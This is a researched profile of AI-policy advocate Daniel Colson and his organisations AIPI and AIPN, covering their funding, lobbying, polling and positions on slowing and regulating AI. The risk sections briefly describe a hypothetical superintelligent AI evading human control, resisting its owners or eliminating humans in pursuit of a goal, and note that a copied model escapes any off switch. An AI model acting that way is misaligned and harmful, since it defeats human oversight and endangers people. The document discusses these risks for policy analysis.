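# Daniel Colson's public positions on AI risk, slowing development and regulation

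## Who is Daniel Colson, and where has he stated his views?

Daniel Colson founded and runs two American non-profits that work on artificial intelligence. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which he started in 2023, polls US voters about AI and studies how government should handle it. The AI Policy Network (AIPN) lobbies Congress. Colson uses the polling to argue that voters in both parties want stricter AI rules than their representatives have passed. He made this argument to TIME in July 2024, when the United States had no comprehensive AI law and, according to the magazine, was unlikely to get one soon.

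Colson and his organisations are mainly concerned with the most advanced forms of AI, and a few terms recur in their work. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Both organisations also write often about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

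### Career

Colson came to AI policy from financial technology. He co-founded CampusPA, a personal assistant company, and Reserve, a company offering financial services in places with high inflation and little banking infrastructure. Peter Thiel and OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman backed Reserve, according to Colson's profile on Manifund, a site where non-profits raise money in public.

The fullest biography of Colson is in the press release that announced the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) in August 2023, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. According to the release, he had spent half of his career researching sociology, history, military theory and the prevention of catastrophes. He helped the writer Samo Burja with *Great Founder Theory*, a manuscript on sociology. In 2023 he was researching AI weapons and how they would affect military strategy and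 political stability, and AIPI promised several articles by him on Palantir's targeting and command software, which was then in use in Ukraine.

All of this comes from his own organisations. None of the biographies mentions technical work in machine learning, so his standing in the debate depends on polling and access to policymakers. The 2023 release calls him "founder" in one paragraph and "co-founder" in another, without naming another founder. AIPI's current site uses "founder".

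### Two organisations, one leadership

In its launch release, AIPI argued that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and to recommend laws. Polls would give the institute access to politicians, who respond to voters, and it would use public feeling to "pressure lawmakers to take action". It planned to focus on catastrophe and extinction, although much of the public discussion at the time was about jobs. Its current website lists polling, policy research, and work with journalists and officials.

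There are probably two groups because their tax statuses allow different amounts of lobbying. AIPI is a 501(c)(3), the American category for charities, and may do only a limited amount of lobbying. AIPN is a 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" organisation, and can make lobbying its main business.

Jeffrey Starr, chief operating officer of both AIPI and AIPN, described AIPN's work in a 2025 fundraising appeal, *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*. AIPN educates federal lawmakers about AGI and extreme risks, and lobbies for measures such as datacentre security and transparency requirements. Over the previous year, it had held more than two dozen private events with members of Congress, divided about equally between the parties. These were typically dinners, and each event lasted one to three hours. AIPI's 2026 appeal on Manifund, *Support the AI Policy Institute for AGI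 preparedness polling and education*, also describes educating lawmakers, but lists polling and media work instead of lobbying.

In that second appeal, AIPI also claims "substantial credit" for a change in Congress. By its count, more than 30 members have now publicly engaged with AGI, superintelligence or loss of control without dismissing them. AIPI was asking for money when it made this claim, and it offers no way to separate its own influence from the effects of everything else that happened in AI in 2025.

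AIPI and AIPN have different legal statuses, but the same few people design or present the research and direct the lobbying that draws on it. Starr wrote that AIPI runs surveys and also supports AIPN's efforts. Colson is executive director of both. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official for AI policy, is president of AIPI and president of government affairs at AIPN, and Daniel Eth, who oversees educational materials, also works for both. In early 2026, AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) presented a survey of voters in closely fought districts and states. It quoted Beall, under his AIPN title, speaking of "our polling".

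### Who pays

AIPI's largest traceable funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives heavily to work on AI risk. Longterm Wiki's *General support of The AI Policy Institute* lists a $142,000 grant from him for 2024. The funder's own record, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, lists $1,635,000 for 2025, with The Hack Foundation as the receiving charity. The fund asks a panel of evaluators how much good they think each additional dollar would do at each applicant, calculates grants from their answers, and lets Tallinn make final adjustments.

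AIPI says in its 2026 appeal that it received the recommended sum, as a $200,000 early grant and $1,435,000 from the main round. It also says the fund gave it about $2.3 million in total over twelve months, which leaves about $665,000 unexplained.

AIPI spent $1.12 million in 2025, less than Tallinn's grant from that year's round. The institute set a base budget of $3.87 million for 2026, with more than half for core staff and about a quarter for polling, research and events. It was still raising money to cover the shortfall.

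Much less is public about AIPN's donors. Starr reported $629,000 received and $125,000 pledged towards a 2025 budget of $1.17 million, "all from individual donors". The one identifiable donor is Jesse Richardson, who gave $100,000 through Manifund. Starr's profile there also lists a $200,000 donation to AIPI. No AI company appears in any of these records, which gives AIPI some grounds for calling itself independent of the industry, but it depends heavily on a funder who shares its concern about extreme risks.

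### What the lobbying filings disclose

Federal lobbying records for AIPN begin in April 2025. Skyline Capitol's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) lists three lobbyists for it: Chris Stewart, who sat in Congress until 2023, and two of his former aides. The stated subject was awareness of advanced AI, including "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence". AIPN still used that phrase in its filings more than a year later.

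The spending has been modest by Washington standards. Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, counted $349,000 over the first three quarters of 2025, of which $264,000 was for in-house work and $85,000 for Skyline. Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc* gives $130,000 for Skyline across four filings that run into the fourth quarter. The two counts are consistent if Skyline received about $45,000 in that quarter.

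By the AI Policy Network's *Lobbying Report* (2026) that Starr signed in July, the list had grown to seven lobbyists, two of them former members of Congress. The bills on it cover a wide range:

- security at advanced AI developers, and the annual defence authorisation bills
- export controls on chips, and remote access to them
- risk evaluation, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers
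- federal money for alignment research and for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body

The incident-reporting bill, the defence bills and some of the trade bills were new since the April report from AI Policy Network (AIPN). These forms list the bills a group lobbied on but not the side it took, so they are good evidence of AIPN's priorities but not of its position on any one clause.

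Neither Colson nor Beall is among the named lobbyists. The law exempts people who spend less than a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying, so a missing name is weak evidence that someone has no dealings with Congress. Colson's Manifund profile credits him with leading AIPN's work with Congress and federal agencies, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Mark Beall, Jr* describes Beall as directing its engagements with Congress and the executive branch.

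### From advocacy group to research organisation

AIPI has come to describe itself in milder terms. In 2023 it called itself a think tank founded "to advocate for ethical oversight of AI", and it planned to press for a broad range of policies to put guardrails on AI and on the development of superintelligence. It still used the line about ethical oversight in September 2024, in AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* (2024), a release about a Californian AI safety bill. Two months earlier, TIME had reported that the institute advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development.

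The change in AIPI's wording is easiest to see on its donation page. In May 2024 the page was titled *Help us Advocate for Regulating AI*, and AIPI gave its mission as reducing extreme risks "through targeted regulation of the AI industry". By April 2026 the title was *Help us Advocate for Government Action on AI* and the method had become "targeted policies affecting AI", though the rest of the text had hardly changed. On its current home page, AIPI goes further and calls itself "an independent research organization" dedicated to public understanding, with AIPN as the separate body for advocacy and lobbying.

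Some of this probably follows from the creation of AIPN as a separate organization for the advocacy. That can't fully explain it, because AIPI still calls itself a "research and advocacy think tank" on its April 2026 donation page and still refers to an "urgent need for public oversight of AI" in its early 2026 poll release. AIPI does real survey research, but it also has a policy aim, which it has never hidden from donors, and readers of its polls should know about both.

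### Where Colson speaks for himself

His traceable public record consists mostly of interviews and press statements, and most of the datable part falls between August 2023 and July 2024.

Press statements are the most numerous source of Colson's views. The AI Policy Institute's poll releases often quote him, starting with the launch release, which contains two long quotations. Later examples include *Poll: Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US*, about a survey fielded on 13 December, probably in 2023; two April releases, *Voters Favor Caution with Dual-Use AI* and *New Poll: Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures*; and an undated release about elections, *New Poll: Voters Prefer Candidates Who Want to Regulate AI*. These statements are prepared texts of a few sentences, nearly all about the institute's own results. They are reliable evidence of the position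 he wanted to take in public, but less reliable evidence of how he would defend it under questioning.

Podcasts would be better for that, and he gave at least four interviews:

- POLITICO Tech's *What the public really thinks about AI* (2023), on 6 December 2023, ran for about 22 minutes. Colson told the host, Steven Overly, that fear of AI's destructive potential is bipartisan and argued that this ought to spur regulators into action.
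- AI-Curious' *AI Risks and Safety* (2023) followed a day later and lasted an hour. Its host, Jeff Wilser, introduced him as "at heart, a tech optimist" and went through several categories of risk with him.
- *Shaping AI Policy To Safeguard Our Technological Future with Daniel Colson*, an episode of the *Regulating AI* podcast, has no date. It treats President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, as recent. Other topics were open-source models, regulatory capture (companies shaping the rules that are meant to restrain them) and employment.
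- Podbean's *Daniel Colson on the American Public's Perception of AI* (2024) is an episode from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, dated 27 March 2024. It covers AIPI's polling.

The readable record of all four programmes is their own show notes. These list the subjects discussed and, in POLITICO's case, summarise one argument, but they aren't enough to establish Colson's exact position. "Tech optimist" is Wilser's phrase for him.

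He has also commented to reporters. TIME printed two substantial quotations from him in July 2024, on what voters want and on a Supreme Court ruling that limited the power of federal agencies. He commented to *Transformer*, a publication on AI policy, in 2025.

In 2025 and 2026, Beall did much of the public communication for the two organisations. The congressional testimony and *New York Post* op-ed that AIPI advertises to donors are both Beall's, though the op-ed had a co-author. The launch release listed Colson's Twitter and Threads accounts, but his longer statements are in the interviews. Much of the record comes from 2023 and 2024, and his words from those years are not reliable evidence of what he would say about the much more capable systems of late 2026.

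### Telling the voices apart

Colson's opinions are separate from poll results, and texts from AIPI or AIPN don't necessarily express them. The 2023 launch release includes all three kinds of material. Its finding that 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development reflects the respondents' views and the wording of the question. In an unsigned passage, AIPI wrote that politicians have an incentive to support "AI slowdown policies". Colson is quoted as saying that powerful and potentially harmful AI development "is not an inevitability" and that policymakers can decide which experiments are worth the risk. His statement is close to AIPI's surrounding text, but he did not use the word "slowdown" there.

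Even a direct quotation from Colson may describe voters' views without stating his own. He told TIME in 2024 that, as he read the polls, voters did not regard a halt to AI development as an option. He then described a "third way", between a halt and free rein for industry, that people "overwhelmingly want". He may well share that preference, but the quotation alone doesn't establish that he does.

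## What does he fear from advanced AI, and does he want it slowed?

Colson fears more than one kind of AI disaster. In his December 2023 interview on AI-Curious, he and Jeff Wilser discussed four: malicious use, arms races between states, superintelligent systems beyond human control, and failures inside the organisations that build AI. These are standard categories in writing about AI risk.

### Four ways to a disaster

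Malicious use requires only a capable model and someone who wants to do harm with it, so a system can be dangerous even when it works as its makers intended. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about several examples in March 2024. One was a medical research system that could help people live longer but could also help create more powerful viruses and biological weapons. Another was a system that could defend computers against attacks or launch them.

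An arms race can lead to a catastrophe that nobody wants. A government that expects a rival to field AI weapons first has a reason to cut testing short and to let machines make decisions that people used to make. Faster weapons then leave less time to catch an error in a crisis. This risk is the closest to Colson's own research on AI weapons.

Loss of control is harder to picture, because no superintelligent system exists to study. UNSW BusinessThink's *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race* gives the usual account, in which the system has no malice but pursues its assigned goal with indifference to human welfare. If told to end climate change, it might determine that the most direct method is to eliminate humans, because they emit greenhouse gases. A developer could forbid that plan, but it is difficult to forbid every plan like it when the system is better at planning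 than the people checking it.

Failures inside AI companies are more mundane. Staff might skip a test to meet a launch date, misread a warning sign or let a thief copy the model. These mistakes make the other dangers worse, since a stolen model can reach a terrorist or a rival state.

In his press statements, Colson mostly stresses misuse and access. Voters "don't want to see AI fall into the wrong hands", he said in September 2023, in AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*. His *Regulating AI* interview also covered the potential for abuse of openly released models, but the last topic listed in the show notes of *Shaping AI Policy To Safeguard Our Technological Future with Daniel Colson* is how AI's rapid evolution challenges humans' role as the "dominant thinkers". AIPI's unsigned texts from the same period put extinction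 and catastrophe first. He probably shares that priority and talks about misuse because voters and reporters grasp it more easily, but his quoted words don't confirm this.

### The nuclear comparison

Colson compared powerful AI with nuclear technology in the AI Policy Institute's spring 2024 statement on dual-use models, which have both beneficial and harmful uses. He said that if people fail to recognise the potentially catastrophic risks, they won't be able to "leverage their transformative power for good".

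Colson, whom Wilser called a tech optimist at heart, expects large benefits from AI but thinks society has to deal with the dangers early to get them. The best available explanation for how he can be both optimistic and so worried is that both attitudes depend on AI becoming very powerful. He pointed to a similar link among voters, saying that those convinced of AI's transformative impact overwhelmingly support safeguards.

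The history of nuclear power gives him some support. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned many people against reactors, including much safer ones. But opponents of regulation can use the same history. His colleague Mark Beall told lawmakers that America lacks nuclear energy "in large part because of that regulatory overcorrection", as quoted in Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*. Beall was arguing for "smart guardrails" at the federal level. The two men's points are compatible if neglect causes an accident that then leads to excessive rules, but in Beall's example caution still prevented the benefits that Colson wants it to protect.

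As technologies, AI and nuclear weapons are similar in some respects, since both can do harm on a national or global scale and both set off rivalry between states. The way governments limited nuclear weapons may also offer lessons. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, sees many parallels between nuclear arms control and any attempt to slow AI, because outsiders would need reliable ways to check what developers were doing.

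AI also differs from nuclear technology in important ways. A single AI model might do both medical research and weapons research, while a reactor and a warhead are separate machines. Anyone can copy a model once its files are public, whereas bomb-grade uranium is scarce and hard to make. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, so governments have something physical to monitor before release, but much less afterwards.

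The largest difference is control. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, points out that a nuclear weapon doesn't form plans or resist the people who own it. Colson's comparison therefore suits misuse and arms races much better than it suits superintelligence, the risk AIPI was founded to address.

### What would count as slowing AI?

People who want AI "slowed" may be asking for any of several policies:

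- A halt stops development, at least for a time. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed pausing it until guardrails exist and banning superintelligence completely, according to Common Dreams.
- A deliberate slowdown lets the work continue at a lower speed. In July 2026 six writers, among them Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* scenario, published a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, "maybe a decade or so". Larsen contrasted this with "just a single year", as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.
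- A ban on superintelligence alone leaves other AI free to advance. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* takes this approach, and holds that AI tools could still do a great deal of good. The proposed ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus and public support, according to the notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a debate on the subject.
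- Safety rules can slow development as a side effect. A company that has to test a model before releasing it will often release it later, although nobody has set a speed limit.

In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a more cautious request for the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A signatory could support building these tools and still oppose a slowdown now.

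Colson's recorded statements are closest to supporting safety rules that slow development as a side effect. The option he described to TIME in July 2024 was "mitigated AI development with guardrails", which allows development to continue. AIPI's language is less precise. Its spring 2024 release repeats the phrase "AI slowdown policies" from its launch release and, in the same sentence, refers to majorities for "slowdown and regulation". One option in its dual-use survey was to develop a technology in a slow, careful and regulated manner, so voters who wanted strict testing but no deliberate delay had to choose the same answer as voters who wanted both.

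### Whose "third way"?

The "third way" that Colson described to TIME was his interpretation of survey results in which voters chose from options his institute had written. In another poll from spring 2024, the options ranged from pausing the technology as a whole to letting companies develop it freely, according to AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*. A middle option tends to look reasonable between such extremes.

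Voters did not always choose the middle. In the dual-use survey, they preferred regulated development for medical research and cybersecurity. But majorities said developers should never build an art generator that could also produce child sexual abuse material, a writing system that could also send scam emails, or a film-making system that could produce fake videos smearing public figures. Colson's summary fits voters' views of AI as a whole better than their views of individual uses, because they were sometimes willing to rule out particular products.

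He probably wants much the same thing he says voters want. In the dual-use statement he contrasted "mitigating the risks before they happen" with a "hands-off, wait-and-see approach", and his warning about catastrophic risks makes clear that he favours the former. At AIPI's launch he had said that dangerous AI development was not inevitable. In these remarks he speaks for himself and supports early intervention without calling for a general halt, but he doesn't say how much delay he would accept or whether he would ban superintelligence.

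Colson's emphasis shifted a little within a year. In September 2023, he said in an AI Policy Institute release that voters worried about AI's growing power, the speed of its progress and the number of people able to use it. By July 2024, he was stressing that they didn't want a halt. This is weak evidence that he changed his mind, because he was summarizing polls that asked different questions, and a person could hold both views at once.

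The evidence for 2025 and 2026 comes from his organisations. AIPN works for policies that "prepare America for AI superintelligence", according to a MATS profile of its head of policy, Peter Wildeford. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reported that voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered. Preparing for superintelligence and setting standards are both different from slowing development. The organisations may have become more moderate, or they may have found language that works better in a Republican Washington. Colson runs both, so he presumably accepts their broad direction, but that doesn't show that his own view of the right pace has changed.

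### The case against slowing, and the replies

Critics of slowing AI mostly address the general position rather than Colson by name. Their simplest objection is that delay could leave people to die of illnesses that faster development would have cured. Samuel, quoted in Mind Matters' *New Poll Says Most People Don’t Want “Super AI”* (2023), wrote that enthusiasts expect superintelligence to bring cures for diseases and better clean energy. In the debate on The Cognitive Revolution, the policy writer Dean Ball opposed a ban on superintelligence and emphasised experimentation, competition and the practical obstacles to enforcing a ban.

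Colson's nuclear comparison contains his reply, which is that society won't get the benefits unless it manages the risks. This argument is effective against people who would ignore the risks altogether, but less so against people who accept modest safeguards and object to long delays, because they can fully agree with it. To answer them, Colson would need some estimate of how much each year of delay reduces the danger, and his statements don't include one.

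China is the more common objection in Washington. In 2025 testimony headed "China Has Caught Up", the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model competed with leading American systems at a lower cost. If the American lead is that small, restraint could give it to China. The Washington Examiner's *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race* argues that "there is no second place".

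Colson's recorded answer on China is about public opinion. Discussing a poll in September 2023, he said that voters' concern about AI advancement was "not about the U.S falling behind China". This may reassure a politician who fears losing votes, but it doesn't address what China would do if America slowed down. Voters were also wary of China, with nearly three-quarters in the same poll wanting to restrict Chinese companies' access to American cloud computing.

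One question in the survey that AIPI gave TIME described something closer to a strategy: the United States would use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements. Voters preferred this to building as fast as possible by about two to one. It would work only if the United States had a lead and some way to bind other countries, and R Street disputes that it has a lead.

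Beall (2025) gave the most developed reply from Colson's circle, in testimony to a House committee on competition with China. He said there are two races. One is for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage, and he wants America to win it "through deregulation and acceleration". The other is towards superintelligence, and it "cannot be won – only survived". For the second, he suggested a narrow dialogue with Beijing and perhaps a treaty, if both sides could verify it. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren also look for common cause between the two countries over loss of control.

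The underlying argument is good. If nobody can control a superintelligent system, no country wins by building it first, and every government has a reason to prevent its creation. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* supports this point with nuclear history. The bomb gave America great influence, but the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than at any other time. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even.

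The weakness in separating the two races is that they use much the same chips, data centres and researchers. Accelerating the commercial race probably accelerates the other, unless governments can agree on a line between them and detect anyone who crosses it. Clark writes that a slowdown would require companies to share information about their development, and tools to verify both that information and the companies' conduct. Companies face a similar problem among themselves because no laboratory can risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

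Other critics doubt that the feared outcomes are likely. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to be transformative but reject the idea that it resembles a separate species. They think people can keep control of AI as a tool without drastic intervention. If they are right, a broad slowdown would have major drawbacks and would guard against something unlikely.

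More recent assessments are less confident in either direction. IFP, which examined the case for "pacing", found empirical support for progress towards fully automated AI research, but said that how far this would speed up AI's capabilities, and how dangerous that would be, is less well understood. It still found some preparatory action justified. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus among experts on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or level off. It also warned that an extreme "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

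That last finding supports Colson's case against "wait-and-see", which needs only a serious possibility that clear warning would arrive too late, not proof that a catastrophe is coming. That possibility justifies testing, monitoring and building the means to slow down. It gives much less support to a long halt, which would certainly have drawbacks and would be beneficial only if the risks that experts dispute are real.

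## What government oversight does he support, and what does he say about the industry?

Colson wants elected officials, rather than AI companies, to set the rules for advanced AI, but has said much less about what those rules should be. He came closest to backing a specific law in the summer of 2024, when he defended SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. For most other measures, the evidence of his views comes from AIPN's lobbying or AIPI's polls, and AIPI can ask voters about a policy without supporting it.

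### Mandatory safety standards

Mandatory standards impose legal duties on a company while it builds and runs its models. The AI Policy Institute described one version to voters in June 2026. Developers would have to take safety and security measures for their most advanced models, with guardrails to stop people from making biological weapons with AI and the AI from evading human control. Under the opposite option, the law would hold only users responsible for illegal activity.

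SB 1047 would have written similar duties into California law. According to a July 2024 release from the AI Policy Institute, the bill would have required developers of large models to test whether a model could cause catastrophic harm, follow safety protocols and protect the model against hackers. It would also have made them liable for any catastrophe their models caused. Colson said policymakers must "take note of this decisive public mandate for AI regulation".

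By August, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was pushing for changes to the bill. The AI Policy Institute described the proposal to voters as holding companies liable only after catastrophic harm had occurred. Other changes under discussion would have removed a planned state office, the Frontier Model Division, and narrowed whistleblower protections. Colson said Californians opposed "Anthropic's attempts to water it down". He told policymakers to heed public support for the version that "tech companies haven't gotten their hands on".

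Both statements are about what voters want, but Colson was also telling legislators which version of a bill to pass. The statements are therefore good evidence that he personally supports mandatory testing and safety rules that apply before any harm occurs.

The timing of enforcement matters a lot for the risks he worries about. A company that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent it and can choose how. But liability alone makes more sense for smaller harms, because no company could pay for an engineered pandemic, and a penalty afterwards wouldn't help the people who had died.

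Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), he objected that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of large systems. Anthropic cautiously supported the bill by then, so Colson's criticism fits the company's position in August but not its position at the time of the veto.

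Newsom's complaint applies to any rule that singles out models by size. Such a rule covers a powerful model before anyone knows how people will use it. This helps guard against catastrophes but also adds costs to harmless uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest regulating large AI developers as companies instead of regulating particular models or uses.

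AIPI has also polled voters on a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, without telling them how it would work. Its June 2026 report lists three ways to build one: governments could control access to the specialised chips, a developer could restrict or withdraw a model already in use, or someone could cut a data centre's power and network connection. None of these would reliably stop a model once someone has copied it to computers elsewhere.

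### Approval before release

Pre-deployment approval means a developer can't release a model until the government agrees. SB 1047 was less strict, because developers would have certified their own compliance. In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute polled voters on the stricter approach, in which a government oversight board would have to certify before release that the company had properly accounted for extreme risks. Two years later, it asked voters about a formal review like the one for new drugs.

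Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, examine that comparison with drugs. They define approval regulation as requiring a minimum of experiments and then a government licence that depends at least partly on those experiments. They warn that simply copying the drug system would work badly for frontier AI. One difference is that a drug remains the same molecule after its trials, while a developer can keep retraining a model and customers can connect it to new tools.

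Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* describes another design, in which approved independent agencies would audit each frontier model against standards from a neutral technical body, and a government entity would issue the licence. The government would not have to do all the testing itself, but the design depends on auditors being financially able to fail a large client.

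Colson welcomed the June 2024 result as support for "an active government approach on AI regulation". He was probably comfortable with certification, since the option voters chose included it. But an active approach could also mean testing rules, security requirements or a new agency, and he didn't ask for licences. The quotation is therefore too weak to show that Colson supports licensing, though AIPI polled on it.

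AIPN's work has more to do with testing than with licensing. Legis1 describes it as an advocate of federal testing protocols. It says AIPN's agenda "aligns with" legislation such as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced systems, and the VET AI Act, which would set guidelines for outside audits. This does not show that AIPN endorsed either bill.

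### A federal agency

Colson told TIME in July 2024 that because Congress was "so slow to act", there was "a lot of interest" in delegating authority to existing agencies or a new one, so that government could respond more quickly. He added that a recent Supreme Court ruling "definitely makes that harder". At the time, the Biden White House was encouraging existing agencies to regulate AI within the areas they already covered.

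The ruling was almost certainly *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, from June 2024. The Court ended a forty-year-old practice in which judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law, so judges now decide for themselves what such a law means.

This is a serious problem for agencies that want to apply old laws to AI, but less so for a new agency, because Congress can still pass a law that clearly gives the agency power over frontier models. That would require Congress to act, though, and its slowness was the reason for delegating.

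Colson was reporting other people's interest in delegation, though he probably shares it, since he treated the ruling as a setback. He didn't say which agency he would choose or what powers it should have. His organisations have focused on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. AIPN has lobbied on its funding, and AIPI asked voters in 2026 whether to authorise it.

### Security, exports and open models

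Several other measures are meant to control who can get hold of a powerful model. They mostly concern its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without paying to train it.

Cybersecurity rules would require developers to protect their models' weights from theft. In its June 2024 survey, AIPI asked about a law requiring "state-of-the-art security" at every lab building the most powerful models. AIPN, another of Colson's organisations, names datacentre security as one of its lobbying aims in its fundraising appeal. Colson himself has called only in general terms for keeping AI out of the wrong hands, usually while describing what voters want.

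Export controls can cover chips, which makes it harder for a rival to train its own systems, or the models themselves, which prevents it from obtaining a finished one. AIPN has lobbied on chips and, according to Legis1, on the "nonproliferation" of advanced models. In the survey for TIME, AIPI asked whether exporting powerful models to potential adversaries should be illegal. Neither the lobbying nor the survey question establishes which controls Colson personally wants.

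A law limiting the release of weights could forbid companies from publishing those of models above a certain level of capability, or require safety tests first. Once the weights are published, the developer can't stop people who have copies from removing the safeguards. Colson discussed the danger of abuse in *Shaping AI Policy To Safeguard Our Technological Future with Daniel Colson*, but the show notes don't mention a particular rule.

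### State laws and preemption

Colson's defence of SB 1047 showed that he was willing to let a state regulate AI before Congress did. In September 2024, he and Dean Ball, a sceptic of AI regulation, wrote a survey about the bill for the AI Policy Institute. One question was whether California should lead if Congress did not act, or leave AI to the federal government to avoid a confusing patchwork of state laws.

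That second argument is the main case for preemption. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which supporters said would keep the rules consistent and give Congress time to write national ones, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025, President Trump issued an order aimed at a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, the latest attempt at federal preemption, according to WLF (2026).

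States have kept passing AI laws in the meantime. According to Brookings, Illinois has enacted the first requirement for annual outside audits of large AI models, following earlier laws in California and New York.

AIPI's June 2026 survey offered voters three options: the federal government could bar states from regulating AI, states could regulate it until Congress passed federal rules, or states could set their own rules indefinitely. The institute called the first option, full preemption, the "weakest-performing proposal" in the survey, which describes the results rather than a policy position. Letting states act until Congress does would fit both Colson's defence of SB 1047 and AIPN's work on federal legislation, but that is an inference.

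### Who should be in charge?

Colson's criticism of the industry is mainly about who makes the decisions. In a January 2024 AI Policy Institute release, he said voters wanted elected officials "to rein in AI, rather than let tech executives take the wheel", and called the numbers a "wake-up call" for them. In June, he said voters supported an approach that ensured public safety and national security, "not an industry-led approach". He also contrasted government action with "free corporate development".

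He was again describing voters' views, but he plainly agreed with them. The usual argument for his position is that a company gets most of the profit from an early release, while the public bears much of the risk.

Government cannot fully exclude the industry, because developers know their models best and regulators need their data, and often their staff, to write sensible tests. Colson objected to companies leading, but his statements leave room for them to advise, since he also said that Americans want "transparency between the government and AI companies".

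Regulatory capture is a danger here because companies that help write the rules may weaken them, or make them so expensive to follow that smaller rivals give up. The *Regulating AI* show notes list the "challenges and risks of regulatory capture in the AI sector", and the timestamps suggest that Colson and his host spent about seven minutes on it. So he regards capture as a real risk, but the notes don't record which kind worries him more or how he would prevent it.

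### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

Many opponents of regulation worry most about the second kind of capture. In a16z's podcast *Catching up on the current moment*, Collin McCune described the ten biggest laboratories inventing their own benchmarks, which a regulator would have to approve, and argued that they could then shape the rules to keep start-ups from competing. Andreessen Horowitz, the firm behind the podcast, invests in start-ups and would lose from such rules, but the mechanism is plausible. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that mandatory government vetting would do little for security and greatly harm competition.

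One reply is that the rules AIPI describes to voters apply to the most advanced models, which few start-ups can afford to train. Another is that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would be odd if they had expected the bill to protect them.

Neither reply settles the matter. SB 1047 didn't require licences, and a start-up that builds on another company's open model would suffer if the law stopped that company from publishing the model. Large developers also now want a say in national rules. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026 (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

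Colson and Ball put a version of this objection to Californian voters, who worried more about malicious use of AI than about concentrated power in the technology industry. That helps explain why a politician might accept the risk, but voters' priorities aren't evidence of how a licence would affect competition. According to Legis1, AIPN also lobbies on antitrust, and antitrust rules could limit the damage if they were combined with licensing.

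### Can the director of a lobbying group complain about lobbying?

Colson attacked Anthropic for trying to change a bill, but his own organisation, AIPN, exists to influence bills. In its defence, AIPN has no AI product to sell and is very small next to the industry. Tanglis and O’Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, counted 3,570 people who lobbied on AI issues in 2025, more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the hiring, counting a lobbyist once for each client. Microsoft had 63 lobbyists, while AIPN listed seven in its July 2026 report. Tanglis and O’Grady work for Public Citizen, which campaigns for AI regulation, but they took their figures from official disclosures.

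This is a good answer to a charge of simple hypocrisy, because Colson was complaining about companies weakening rules that would bind them, not about lobbying in general. It is a weaker answer to the narrower complaint that he calls AIPI's results a "public mandate" while also directing the group that can take that mandate to Congress. A company's lobbyist doesn't claim to speak for the public. Publishing the full questions and working with Ball on their wording protect against this conflict better than the absence of a commercial interest does.

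### How US policy compares in late 2026

The federal government now has more influence over AI releases than it did when Colson made these statements, though Congress has had little to do with that. President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary testing programme for frontier models. Ball called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*.

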